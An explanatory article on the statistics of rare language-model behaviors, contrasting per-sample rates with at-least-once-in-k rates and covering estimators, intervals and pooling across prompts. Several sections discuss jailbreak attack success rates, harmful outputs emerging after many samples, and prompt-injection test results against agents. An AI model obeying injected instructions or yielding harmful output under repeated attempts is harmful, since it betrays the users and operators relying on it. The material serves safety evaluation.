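# Per-sample rates and at-least-once-in-k rates for rare model behaviors

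## The two quantities and the formula that links them

A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, usually picking each token at random from weighted candidates. Sending the same prompt twice will therefore often produce two different answers, and a behavior may appear in only one of them. Examples include a correct proof, an invented citation, or instructions that the developer trained the model not to give. The per-sample rate is the probability that a single answer shows the behavior, and the at-least-once rate is the probability that at least one of several answers shows it.

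These two numbers can differ greatly. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests, worded plainly and without any jailbreak (a prompt manipulation meant to get past a model's refusals). They first generated one answer per request by always taking the most probable next token. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, the same model gave at least one harmful answer for 74.0% of the requests.

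Whether a high at-least-once-in-k rate is good or bad depends on the behavior. A programmer who can test every candidate program needs only one in a hundred to work, so this rate is more useful to them than the per-sample rate. For a company whose chatbot answers millions of messages, a harmful response can be rare in any single message and still be likely to occur at least once.

A prompt is everything the model receives before it answers, including any standing instructions. A sample, also called an attempt or a trial, is one complete output for that prompt under fixed settings. These settings include the temperature, a number that flattens the model's next-token probabilities when raised and sharpens them when lowered. For an agent, which is a model that acts through tools over many steps, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026)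 defines one sample as a whole run at the task.

Each sample either shows the behavior or doesn't, and a judge decides which. The judge can be a person, a fixed rule such as a set of software tests, or another model. Angell and colleagues used a judge model that gives each answer one of five scores from 0 to 1, and they counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. With a different cut-off, they would have measured a slightly different behavior, at a different rate. The formulas below assume that the judge's verdicts are correct.

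The symbol p stands for the per-sample rate for one prompt and one group of settings. It is fixed but usually unknown. Milletarì and Kundu point out that repeated attempts randomize the outcome but do not change the underlying probability. The symbol q_k stands for the at-least-once rate over k attempts.

### From one attempt to k attempts

The easiest way to q_k is through the opposite event. A behavior can appear at least once in a great many ways: on attempt 1 only, on attempts 3 and 7, on all of them. It can fail to appear in just one way, which is for every attempt to come out clean. A single attempt is clean with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds for the next, the probabilities multiply, so two attempts are both clean with probability (1 − p)² and k attempts are all clean with probability (1 − p)^k. What remains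 is the chance that at least one was not clean:

q_k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The formula is the same whether or not the behavior is wanted. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) applies it to both kinds of outcome, giving as examples a solution to one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics and a cyberattack on a country's infrastructure.

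| Attempts (k) | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | above 99.999% | 99.995% | 63.2% |

Nearly the same figures recur along the diagonals because, for small p, the at-least-once rate depends almost entirely on the product of k and p. A behavior ten times rarer therefore needs about ten times as many attempts to reach the same at-least-once rate. The behavior becomes more likely than not to have appeared after roughly 0.69/p attempts, which is 69 attempts for a rate of 1%, 693 for 0.1%, and 6,932 for 0.01%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack that works 1% of the time, which has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 tries even though its success rate per try is unchanged.

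Later attempts add less to the at-least-once rate than earlier ones. The hundredth attempt can only change the result if none of the first 99 produced the behavior, so it adds p(1 − p)^99. At a per-sample rate of 1%, that is 0.37 percentage points, compared with 1 percentage point for the first attempt.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, and when it does, the true q_k can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. Kazdan and colleagues assume fresh draws with a fixed probability and explicitly exclude methods in which later attempts use information from earlier ones, such as a model reflecting on its own failure, a program repaired using error messages, or an attacker who rewrites the prompt after each refusal. In those cases the rate changes from one attempt to the next. The probability of a clean run is still a product, but each factor must be the chance that an attempt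 is clean given that all earlier ones were. An attacker who learns something useful from each refusal will reach a given q_k in fewer attempts than the fixed-p formula predicts.

Attempts can also have too much in common. In the extreme case, a server stores its first answer and returns it every time, so a thousand attempts amount to one. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes a check for this and reports 100 unique outputs for every combination of prompt and temperature, with no sign of duplicates.

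 Distinct texts rule out a stored answer, though not a subtler link.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) covers the subtler case where all k attempts share a hidden state, such as a tool being down that day. A given day is then good or bad for every attempt. Long streaks of the same outcome, including streaks without the behavior, become more common than they would be if the attempts were independent, so the true q_k is at or below the formula's value. The paper treats a large gap between the two values as a warning to inspect the attempts before counting them as separate trials.

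### Expected counts and probabilities

Multiplying k by p gives the expected count, the average number of occurrences in k attempts. This is quicker than raising 1 − p to a power to get the at-least-once rate, and for rare behaviors and modest k the two results are nearly equal. The at-least-once rate never exceeds kp, and under independence it is lower by at most k(k − 1)p²/2. At an expected count of 0.01, kp overstates the at-least-once rate by about half a percent of its value. At 0.1 the overstatement is about 5% (10% against a true 9.5%), which is still accurate enough for most purposes. At 1 the approximation fails, because it implies that the behavior is certain when the probability is about 63%. At 10, kp is still a valid expected count but can't be a probability.

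The difference comes from repeats. An expected count includes every occurrence, while q_k registers only whether there was one.

If a harmful output has a per-sample rate of one in a million and a service handles a million queries a day, the service produces one harmful output a day on average. The chance of at least one on a given day is 63%, because about 37% of days have none, 37% have exactly one, and 26% have two or more. Over a year, the service would produce about 365 harmful outputs and have about 134 days without any. Angell and colleagues use the same numbers in a footnote but treat the average and the probability as equal. Their average of one a day is correct, but the probability is 63%. Raising it to 95% would take about three million queries.

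Expected counts have the advantage of not requiring independence. Suppose a fault occurs on one day in a million and makes all million answers that day harmful. The expected count is still one harmful output a day, but the chance of seeing any on a given day is one in a million, compared with 63% if failures were independent. The expected count is therefore the right figure for total harm over a long period, but it does little to predict whether a given day will have any harmful outputs.

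### Names for the same thing, and for different things

The at-least-once rate has several names, and in tests of ability it is called pass@k. The name comes from earlier work on program synthesis, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) made it standard. In that paper, the model writes k programs for each problem, and the problem counts as solved if any of them passes the tests. Pass@1, averaged over problems, is the mean per-sample rate.

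Researchers who study attacks report an attack success rate, or ASR. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that this is normally a share of attack goals rather than of attacks, where a goal is something like one harmful request, and that papers differ in how many attempts they allow to reach each goal. The ASR is an average of p with one attempt per goal and an average of q_100 with a hundred. Many papers call both "ASR".

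Some authors add the number of attempts to the name. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, gives an ASR@1 of 46.0%, rising to 51.0%, 53.4% and 55.0% for two, three and four runs. (Putting 46% into the formula would predict 91% for four runs; the formula holds for a single prompt, and tasks differ in their rates.)

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a comparison that went wrong because the figures lacked such a label. An earlier study reported an ASR of 0.89 for one attack and 0.31 for another. For the first attack, the researchers sampled 392 responses per request, eight under each of 49 decoding settings, and judged only the most promising one. For the second, they sampled one response per request. A request with a per-sample rate of 1% has a 98% chance of yielding at least one success in 392 attempts, so comparing the two figures reveals very little about which attack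 is better.

The term "Top-1" has at least two meanings. Chouldechova and colleagues use it for the share of goals on which at least one of K attempts succeeds, which is an at-least-once rate. They found that another paper computes a separate success rate for each attack template across all goals and reports the highest. That rate can be much lower than the share of goals on which at least one template succeeds, since different templates may work on different goals.

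"Best-of-N" also has two meanings. In work on attacks, it usually means N attempts at one goal with any success counting, so N is the same as k. Elsewhere, it means drawing N answers, rating them with a scoring model, and keeping the highest-rated one. Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025) use the second sense in *Majority of the Bests* and report that the method's performance degrades drastically when the scoring model is imperfect. Nguyen and colleagues likewise use "best-of-K" to mean picking the highest-scoring response.

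The results of Chen and colleagues show how far apart the meanings can be. Their model Codex-S solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with one sample each. With 100 samples per problem, it produced at least one correct program for 77.5% of them. When the researchers submitted only the one sample of the 100 to which the model had assigned the highest average log-probability per token, the share fell to 44.5%. They describe pass@k as best-of-k with an oracle choosing the sample. Unlike a user who can't check the answers, an attacker who can recognize a useful answer on sight nearly has that oracle.

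Majority voting, also called self-consistency, keeps the most frequent answer among the samples. Taking more samples does not always make it more accurate, and *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves this even for a version that weights the votes with accurate scores. For example, if a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 70%, a majority of three samples is right 21.6% of the time and a majority of five is right 16.3% of the time. Meanwhile, the chance that the right answer appears at least once rises from 65.7% with three samples to 83.2% with five.

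### Every attempt in a row

A customer-service agent that handles a refund correctly on one try in three is a liability. For uses that need consistent success, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability s, pass^k equals s^k. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, which has about a 42% chance of succeeding in three trials in a row. Its chance of succeeding at least once in those three trials is 98%.

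The drop can be steep in practice. On the retail tasks of *τ-bench*, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time on a single trial, and its pass^8 was about 25%. Much newer models show the pattern on much easier questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, grouped elementary questions into families of four related prompts. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of single prompts correctly and got at least one prompt right in every family, but on average they met the all-four standard only 85.8% of the time. (A family is four variants of a question, so this is a cousin of pass^k and not quite the same quantity.)

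For safety, pass^k gives the same information as q_k. If "success" means a safe answer, then s = 1 − p, and the probability of k safe answers in a row is (1 − p)^k, which equals 1 − q_k. For example, a model that answers a prompt safely 99.9% of the time has a 36.8% chance of answering it safely 1,000 times in a row, and the table above lists the remaining 63.2%, the chance of at least one unsafe answer. The formula (1 − p)^k assumes that attempts are independent, but pass^k = 1 − q_k holds even when they aren't, because a series of answers either contains an unsafe one or doesn't.

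For the same event, pass@k and pass^k do not generally add up to 1. If the event is success, subtracting pass^k from 1 gives the rate of at least one failure, which counts tasks with mixed results as well as tasks the model never solved. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage analytical work, ran GLM-5.3-Flash three times on each of 48 tasks of one type and reports a pass@3 of 54.2% and a pass^3 of 31.2%. The model succeeded at least once on 26 tasks and all three times on 15, so it had mixed results on 11 and never solved 22. Adding the 11 and the 22 gives 33 tasks with at least one failure, an at-least-once failure rate of 69%.

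## Estimating the at-least-once rate from a finite sample

The formula for q_k needs the per-sample rate p, which an evaluator can't observe directly. The evaluator can only draw n samples for a prompt, have the judge mark each one, and count the c samples that show the behavior (the hits). There are several ways to estimate q_k from n and c, and the most natural one gives estimates that are too low on average.

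The crudest method estimates the at-least-once rate directly, without estimating p. The evaluator draws many batches of k samples and reports the share of batches that contain at least one hit. Chen and colleagues took the metric from earlier work that used this method. They accept that the method is right on average but object to its high variance, which means that its results vary widely from one run of the experiment to the next.

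The swings are large because a yes-or-no record discards most of the information in the samples. With k = 100, a batch with one hit and a batch with forty are both recorded as "yes", although the second is evidence of a far higher rate. The record for k = 100 is also useless for estimating q_10 or q_50, so each value of k would need its own batches.

### Counting the subsets that contain a hit

The alternative that Chen and colleagues made standard is to draw more than k samples and keep the count. They drew 200 per programming problem and reported values of k up to 100. Any k of the n samples could have been the k attempts, so the estimate is the share of all possible groups of k that contain at least one hit. Write C(n, k) for the number of different groups of k that one can pick from n samples. Of these, C(n − c, k) consist only of clean samples, which leaves

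estimate of q_k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If one of four samples is a hit and k = 2, three of the six possible pairs contain the hit, so the estimate is 50%. If fewer than k samples are not hits, every group of k must contain a hit, so the estimate is 100%.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole experiment would approach the true q_k. Walder and Karkhanis (2025) give a short proof in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*. Any group of k samples chosen before drawing, such as the first k, contains a hit with probability q_k by definition. If a group scores 1 when it contains a hit and 0 when it doesn't, its expected score is q_k. The estimator is the average score of all C(n, k) groups, so its expected value is also q_k. The groups overlap, which makes their scores correlated, but correlation doesn't change the expected value of an average.

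Chen and colleagues prove the same thing by algebra. The chance of exactly i hits is C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)^(n−i). Multiplying C(n, i) by C(n − i, k)/C(n, k) gives C(n − k, i), so the average of the subtracted term is

Σ C(n − k, i) pⁱ(1 − p)^(n−i) = (1 − p)^k × Σ C(n − k, i) pⁱ(1 − p)^(n−k−i)

where i runs from 0 to n − k. The last sum adds up all the probabilities for n − k samples and therefore equals 1, which leaves (1 − p)^k, the chance of k clean attempts.

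The subset proof applies in slightly more cases than the algebra. It requires every group of k samples to have the same chance of containing a hit, which can be true even when the samples are not independent. For example, if a tool outage affects all samples drawn on one day, the estimator is still right on average for k attempts made within a single day.

Computing the two binomial coefficients directly is a bad idea. C(200, 100) is about 9 × 10⁵⁸, and C(2000, 1000) has 601 digits, too many for ordinary floating-point numbers. Most of the factors cancel, and what remains is a product of c terms:

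C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) = (1 − k/n) × (1 − k/(n − 1)) × … × (1 − k/(n − c + 1))

For a rare behavior c is small, so there is very little to multiply. In Python:

```python
def at_least_once(n, c, k):
    if k > n:
        raise ValueError("needs at least k samples")
    if n - c < k:
        return 1.0
    clean = 1.0
    for i in range(n - c + 1, n + 1):
        clean *= 1 - k / i
    return 1 - clean
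```

Without the first check, a call with k larger than n would pass the second check and return 1, even for a prompt that produced no hits.

Walder and Karkhanis extend the idea from yes-or-no verdicts to graded scores by estimating the expected highest score among k attempts. They sort the n scores from lowest to highest and give the i-th one the weight C(i − 1, k − 1)/C(n, k), which is the share of groups of k in which it is the highest. For example, four answers with harm scores of 0, 0, 0.25 and 1 have an expected highest score of about 0.58 over two attempts. They developed the method to train models on this quantity, but it would equally suit a safety evaluator who does not want to choose a cut-off for "harmful".

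### Why the plug-in estimate is too low

A simpler method is to put the observed rate c/n into the formula for q_k, which gives the plug-in estimate 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. With 200 samples, two hits and k = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%. The unbiased estimate from the same data is 1 − (100/200)(99/199), or 75.1%.

Chen and colleagues explain that the gap arises because the plug-in estimate corresponds to drawing k samples with replacement from the pool of n. A hundred such draws from a pool of 200 will include repeats and reach only about 79 different samples on average, whereas 100 real attempts would each produce a new sample.

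The plug-in estimate is too low on average because 1 − (1 − p)^k is concave in p for any k above 1. The curve climbs steeply at first and then flattens, so an observed rate that is too low reduces the estimate by more than an equally large error in the other direction raises it. With k = 100, one hit in 200 gives 39.4% and three hits give 77.9%. These average 58.7%, below the 63.4% for two hits. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function is never above the function's value at the average. For large n, the shortfall is roughly k(k − 1)p(1 − p)^(k−1)/(2n).

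The biased method gives exactly the right answer for two hits if the true rate is 1%, but the number of hits varies by chance from sample to sample. The table shows what both methods give for each possible count when p is 1%, n is 200 and k is 100. The true q_100 is 63.4%.

| Hits in 200 samples | Chance of this count | Unbiased estimate | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.4% | 0% | 0% |
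| 1 | 27.1% | 50.0% | 39.4% |
| 2 | 27.2% | 75.1% | 63.4% |
| 3 | 18.1% | 87.7% | 77.9% |
| 4 | 9.0% | 93.9% | 86.7% |
| 5 or more | 5.2% | 97.0% or more | 92.0% or more |
| Average | | 63.4% | 54.7% |

No count makes the unbiased estimate equal 63.4%, because it is correct only on average. On a single prompt it is no more accurate than the plug-in estimate, with a root-mean-square error here of 29.6 percentage points against 28.8. *QuestA* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, rejects the plug-in formula for its "excessive variance", but the plug-in estimate has the lower variance in this example, and Chen and colleagues also say that the unbiased estimator can vary slightly more.

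The argument for the unbiased estimator is that averaging over many prompts reduces random error but not bias. Over 164 prompts that all had a 1% rate, the random error of the unbiased average would fall to about 2.3 points, while the plug-in average would still be 8.7 points too low.

The bias also depends on n, so estimates from different sample sizes are not directly comparable. For the same model and the same 1% rate, the plug-in estimate of q_100 averages 54.7% with 200 samples and 61.6% with 1,000. An attack could therefore appear to gain seven points just because it was tested with more samples. Chen and colleagues found that the bias does not fully disappear even when n is more than five times k.

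### Fewer samples than attempts

No cleverer formula can give an unbiased estimate of q_k from fewer than k samples. Walder and Karkhanis derive this from a 1950 theorem of the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, and the argument is short. Suppose someone proposes an estimator that returns the value g(c) after c hits in n samples. Its average is

Σ g(i) C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)^(n−i)

where i runs from 0 to n. Whatever values g takes, this is a polynomial in p of degree at most n. The target, 1 − (1 − p)^k, is a polynomial of degree exactly k. An unbiased estimator must match the target for every p between 0 and 1, and two polynomials that agree on a whole interval are the same polynomial, so n must be at least k.

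With one sample, an estimator can return one value for a clean sample and another for a hit, so its average is a linear function of the per-sample rate p. The probability of at least one hit in two attempts is 2p − p², which is quadratic, so the estimator can be unbiased for at most two values of p.

Evaluators who need q_k for k above n must therefore either accept some bias or assume something about how p varies across prompts. Kazdan and colleagues make such an assumption to predict success at large k.

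An unbiased estimator exists when n = k, but it has little use. The only group of k samples is the whole set, so the estimate is 0 if there were no hits and 1 if there were any, just as in the crude yes-or-no method. The problem is milder when n is slightly larger than k. A single hit gives an estimate of k/n, so with 110 samples and k = 100, the first hit raises the estimate from 0 to 91%.

### How much the estimate varies

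*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for business agents, gives an exact formula for the variance of the pass@k estimator on one task. The variance is the sum of the squared estimates for each possible count, each weighted by the probability of that count, minus q_k². Its square root is the standard error. Milletarì and Kundu derive both the variance and the estimator's finite-sample distribution. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) are therefore wrong to say in *Don't Pass@k* that the variance has no closed-form expression and that evaluators must approximate it by resampling their data. Their other criticism, that the metric is unstable as k approaches n, is fair.

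For large n, Walder and Karkhanis give a simpler approximation to the variance:

k² p(1 − p)^(2k−1) / n

The standard error is largest when p is 1/(2k), where the expected count in k attempts is one half and q_k is about 39%. It is small when q_k is near 0 or 1. At moderate n, the approximation somewhat understates the standard error. With p at 1%, k at 100 and n at 200, it gives 26.0 percentage points, and the exact figure is 29.6.

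*MaP* (2025), a paper on evaluating models during pre-training, uses a similar large-n approximation and concludes that the estimator's variance is drastically lower than that of a single pass-or-fail trial. For rare behaviors, the variance can be higher instead. In the same example, the approximate variance is nearly seven times that of a single trial, because increasing the number of attempts also magnifies the effect of any error in p.

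The next table keeps p at 1% and k at 100 and varies the number of samples. The second column assumes the evaluator splits the samples into separate batches of 100 and records whether the behavior appears in each. The third assumes the evaluator uses all subsets of 100.

| Samples (n) | Standard error, separate batches | Standard error, all subsets | Average plug-in estimate (true value 63.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
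| 100 | 48.2 points | 48.2 points | 47.1% |
| 200 | 34.1 points | 29.6 points | 54.7% |
| 400 | 24.1 points | 19.6 points | 58.9% |
| 1,000 | 15.2 points | 11.9 points | 61.6% |

Using all subsets gives a modest improvement over separate batches, which would need about 600 samples to match what the subset method achieves with 400.

The usual advice, which comes from a paper on diffusion language models, *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), is to take n between 2k and 4k. *QuestA* uses at least 2k, as did Chen and colleagues. Fang, Liu and colleagues calculated the margin of error by assuming that every problem in a benchmark had the value of p that makes the estimator noisiest. With n = 128 and k = 32, the 95% margin of error was ±3.4 points for a benchmark of 164 problems and ±7.9 points for one of 30. With n = 32 and k = 16, it was ±5.0 points for the 164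 problems. They note that the margin should be smaller on real benchmarks, since many problems have a rate of exactly zero and add no noise.

Those margins are for averages over a whole benchmark. Without the averaging, the worst-case margin for a single prompt is about ±64 points at n = 2k and ±43 points at n = 4k. So the advice suits a leaderboard but not a safety team with one worrying prompt. That team would need about 70 times k samples to be sure of a margin of ±10 points, by the large-n approximation.

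An evaluator with many prompts can also draw more samples from some prompts than from others. Kazdan and colleagues prove that, for an average of plug-in estimates, the best number of samples for each prompt is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p)^(2k−1), the same expression that appears in the variance. For large k, most of the samples should go to prompts with low rates. The rule depends on the rates the evaluator is trying to measure, so in practice Kazdan and colleagues approximate it by repeatedly sampling the prompt that looks hardest so far.

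### Intervals for q_k, and what zero hits mean

An estimate of q_k this noisy needs an interval around it. The easiest way to get one is to compute an interval for p and apply the formula to its lower and upper limits. Because q_k always rises with p, the resulting interval for q_k has the same confidence level. The concavity that biases the plug-in estimate does not affect that confidence level.

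For two hits in 200 samples, the exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) method gives a 95% interval for p of about 0.12% to 3.6%. The corresponding interval for q_100 is about 11% to 97%. So although the point estimate of q_100 is 75.1%, 200 samples are too few to tell whether the behavior would usually appear in 100 attempts.

When the behavior appears in none of the n attempts, the unbiased and plug-in estimates are both 0. *One Success Isn't Reliability* suggests computing the standard error with the observed rate in place of the true one, which also gives 0. The evaluator knows only that the behavior did not occur in those attempts, but an estimate of 0 with a standard error of 0 makes it look certain that the behavior never occurs.

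The upper limit for p handles this case correctly. It is the largest p that would still have a 5% chance of producing n clean samples, so it satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Raising both sides to the power k/n turns the left side into (1 − p)^k, the chance of k clean attempts, and the 95% upper limit on q_k is therefore

1 − 0.05^(k/n)

After 300 clean samples, the upper limit on p is just under 1%, but the upper limit on q_100 is 63%. The limit on q_k depends only on the ratio of n to k. It is 95% when n equals k and 26% when n is ten times k. To get it down to 5%, an evaluator needs about 58 clean samples for every attempt, or 5,840 for k = 100.

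### Bayesian alternatives

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution that describes which values of p are plausible before sampling, and updates it with the observed count to get a posterior. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) points out that a posterior for p leads directly to error bars for the chance of at least one success in k attempts. One can draw many values of p from the posterior, compute that chance for each, and use the spread of the results as the error bars.

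A uniform prior, which treats every p from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, mainly changes the point estimate after zero hits. The posterior mean of q_k after n clean samples is k/(n + k + 1). For 300 clean samples and k = 100, this is 25%, while the unbiased estimator gives 0. The 95% upper limit barely changes, from 63.2% to 63.0%.

These figures depend on the prior, however. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1. With it, the same 300 clean samples give a posterior mean of 13% and an upper limit of about 47%. The prior's effect shrinks quickly as the behavior appears in more samples, but it is large when the behavior has not yet appeared. Readers can't check such an estimate unless the report states which prior it used.

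For a set of prompts, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* recommends a hierarchical model, which also estimates how rates are distributed across prompts, and says it is unclear how to construct a non-Bayesian interval for this case. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) offers a hierarchical model for small budgets that describes the rates with a mixture of beta distributions (flexible curves on the range from 0 to 1). It derives a formula and a 95% interval for pass^k, which equals 1 − q_k when "success" means a clean answer. The interval is symmetric around the estimate, so it can extend below 0 or above 1 when rates are extreme.

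Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, keep a separate posterior for each prompt and combine them into whatever summary the evaluator needs, including the rate on the worst prompt. They tested GPT-4o mini on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench that a model should refuse. Most requests had refusal rates above 95%, but with 90% probability, at least one had a refusal rate below 2%, so nearly every attempt at it would succeed.

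The method also chooses to sample next the prompt where another sample should reduce uncertainty most. To estimate how many prompts exceed a threshold rate, it needed 43% to 44% fewer samples on two agent benchmarks than sampling every prompt equally. On JailbreakBench, it needed 54% to 84% fewer samples at thresholds of 80% and below, but no fewer at a threshold of 95%, because almost all the prompts behaved alike there.

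The ordinary formulas assume that the evaluator fixed n in advance, so they don't hold for adaptive sampling of this kind. If the true rate is 1% and an evaluator samples until the first hit, then reports one hit in n, the reported rate averages about 4.7%, because the evaluator always stops just after a hit. Kher and colleagues note that a posterior stays valid when the evaluator uses earlier results to choose what to sample next. Its validity still depends on how reasonable the prior and the model are.

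Hariri and colleagues propose replacing pass@k for ranking models. They would report the posterior mean of the per-sample success rate with an interval, and call two models tied when their intervals overlap. With a uniform prior and yes-or-no verdicts, the posterior mean for a question is (c + 1)/(n + 2). They prove that this ranks models in the same order as average accuracy, so the main addition is the interval.

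As evidence, they compared 11 models on mathematics competitions with up to 80 trials per question. On the HMMT 2025 problems, their ranking settled after about 44 trials on average, while the best pass@k ranking took about 70. On BrUMO 2025, the figures were 27 and 49. But each method had to reproduce the ranking by average accuracy over all 80 trials, so the comparison shows that pass@k is a slow way to measure average accuracy. An evaluator who wants to know whether a behavior will appear in 100 attempts needs more than a precise average of the per-sample rates.

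## Why an average rate does not fix the at-least-once rate

Two sets of 100 prompts can have the same average per-sample rate of 1% but very different at-least-once rates. In the even set, every prompt has a rate of 1%. In the lopsided set, one prompt produces the behavior every time and the other 99 never do. An evaluator who draws one sample per prompt should expect one hit from either set. With 100 attempts per prompt, the average at-least-once rate is 63.4% for the even set but 1% for the lopsided one, because extra attempts don't change the result for any of its prompts.

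The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k is correct for each prompt in both sets. It gives the wrong answer when p is the average rate, because that treats the whole set as one prompt. This is why it failed on the V³AST-Bench figures.

### The mean rate sets a ceiling

Jensen's inequality explains this error, just as it explained why the plug-in estimate is too low on average. But p now varies because the prompts really differ, so drawing more samples from each prompt doesn't reduce the variation as it did when the variation came from sampling noise.

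Write f(p) for 1 − (1 − p)^k and m for the mean of p over the prompts. The second derivative of f is −k(k − 1)(1 − p)^(k−2), which is never positive, so the curve never rises above any of its tangents. For the tangent at m, this means

f(p) ≤ f(m) + f′(m)(p − m)

Now average both sides over the prompts. The differences p − m average to zero, which leaves

average q_k ≤ 1 − (1 − m)^k

For k of 2 or more, the two sides are equal only if every prompt has the same rate.

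More attempts can't lower a prompt's chance of showing the behavior, so q_k is at least p for each prompt and the average q_k is at least m. A mean rate of 1% is therefore compatible with any average q_100 from 1%, as in the lopsided set, to 63.4%, as in the even set. If half the prompts have a rate of 2% and the rest have a rate of zero, the average q_100 is 43.4%. If ten prompts have a rate of 10% and the rest have a rate of zero, it is 10.0%.

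For two attempts, the average of 2p − p² across prompts is 2m − m² minus the variance of p, so the formula overstates the average q_2 by exactly that variance. For larger k, the mean and variance are not enough to determine the error, which also depends on the finer shape of the distribution.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) tested both parts of this on real data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. They used 128 mathematics problems attempted by the Pythia family of open models and 159 harmful requests put to several chat models, including Claude and GPT-4. On each individual problem or request, the at-least-once rate approached 100% at the exponential pace the formula implies. For most of the models, the average at-least-once rate over the set approached 100% far more slowly, because a few prompts had very low per-sample rates.

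### Pooling attempts from different prompts

Pooling raw counts across prompts leads to the same mistake. Suppose an evaluator draws 200 samples for each prompt in the two sets above and gets 200 hits in 20,000 samples from each set. Putting n = 20,000 and c = 200 into the subset estimator gives a q_100 of 63.5% for both sets. Applying the estimator to each prompt and averaging the results gives the correct value of 1% for the lopsided set.

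The pooled figure does give the chance of at least one hit when each of the 100 attempts uses a prompt picked at random from the set, and the mean rate is enough to calculate it. A chatbot that receives unrelated messages from many users is closer to this case than to that of an attacker who keeps trying for one goal.

Unequal rates can also raise the chance of a hit. If an evaluator tries each prompt once, a hit is certain in the lopsided set but has a 63.4% chance in the even set. The chance of getting no hits is the product of all the values of 1 − p, and for a given mean rate that product is largest when the rates are equal. So for the lopsided set, "the chance of a hit in 100 attempts" can be 1%, 63.4% or 100%, depending on how the attempts are distributed across the prompts.

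Pooling distorts the average further when some prompts get more samples than others, as in the adaptive schemes described earlier. If 99 prompts never show the behavior and get 10 samples each, while one suspicious prompt has a 10% rate and gets 1,000 samples, the pooled rate is about 5%, even though the mean rate over the prompts is 0.1%.

It is better to estimate q_k for each prompt from its own n and c, then average the estimates with equal weights or weights fixed in advance. The standard error should be the standard deviation of the prompt-level estimates divided by the square root of the number of prompts. Statisticians call this clustering the errors by prompt.

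In the lopsided set, treating the 20,000 samples as independent gives the mean rate of 1% a standard error of 0.07 percentage points. Accounting for clustering by prompt raises it to 1 percentage point, 14 times as large, because 200 samples from a prompt that always or never shows the behavior contain no more information than one. The larger error applies if the 100 prompts represent a wider population. An evaluator who cares only about these 100 prompts can leave out the differences between them and count only the sampling noise within each.

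### Attempts and scenarios in prompt-injection tests

Published results are rarely detailed enough to test this, because most give either a share of attempts or a share of goals, but not both. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety and capability document released with that model in July, gives both for prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides an instruction in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email. The attack succeeds if the agent obeys the instruction. Each test scenario is one task containing such an attack, and it counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeds.

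The coding and computer-use tests used Shade, an automated attacker built by the security firm Gray Swan, with 200 attempts per scenario. The browser tests used attacks by professional red-teamers (people hired to test a system by attacking it), with 10 attempts per scenario. The fourth column below shows the result of putting the attempt-level rate into the formula, as if all scenarios were equally easy to break. The last column shows the average number of successful attempts per broken scenario. Every row is for a model with extended thinking on and no added safeguards.

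| Test and model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Broken if all rates were equal | Successes per broken scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 | 3.5 |
| Coding, Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 19 | 3.6 |
| Coding, Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 24 | 4.5 |
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 40 | 24 |
| Computer use, Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 | 15 |
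| Computer use, Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 14 | 29 |
| Browser, Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 41 | 4.3 |
| Browser, Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 12 | 1.3 |
| Browser, Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 126 | 5.0 |
| Browser, Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 125 | 5.4 |

The formula predicts too many broken scenarios in every row, usually by a wide margin. Chance can't explain Opus 5's coding result. If every scenario had a rate of 0.56%, the number broken would average 27, with a standard deviation of about 3, but only 13 were broken. Opus 4.8 had a rate of 7%. If every scenario had that rate, 200 clean attempts in a row would be almost impossible, yet 17 of its 40 coding scenarios were never broken.

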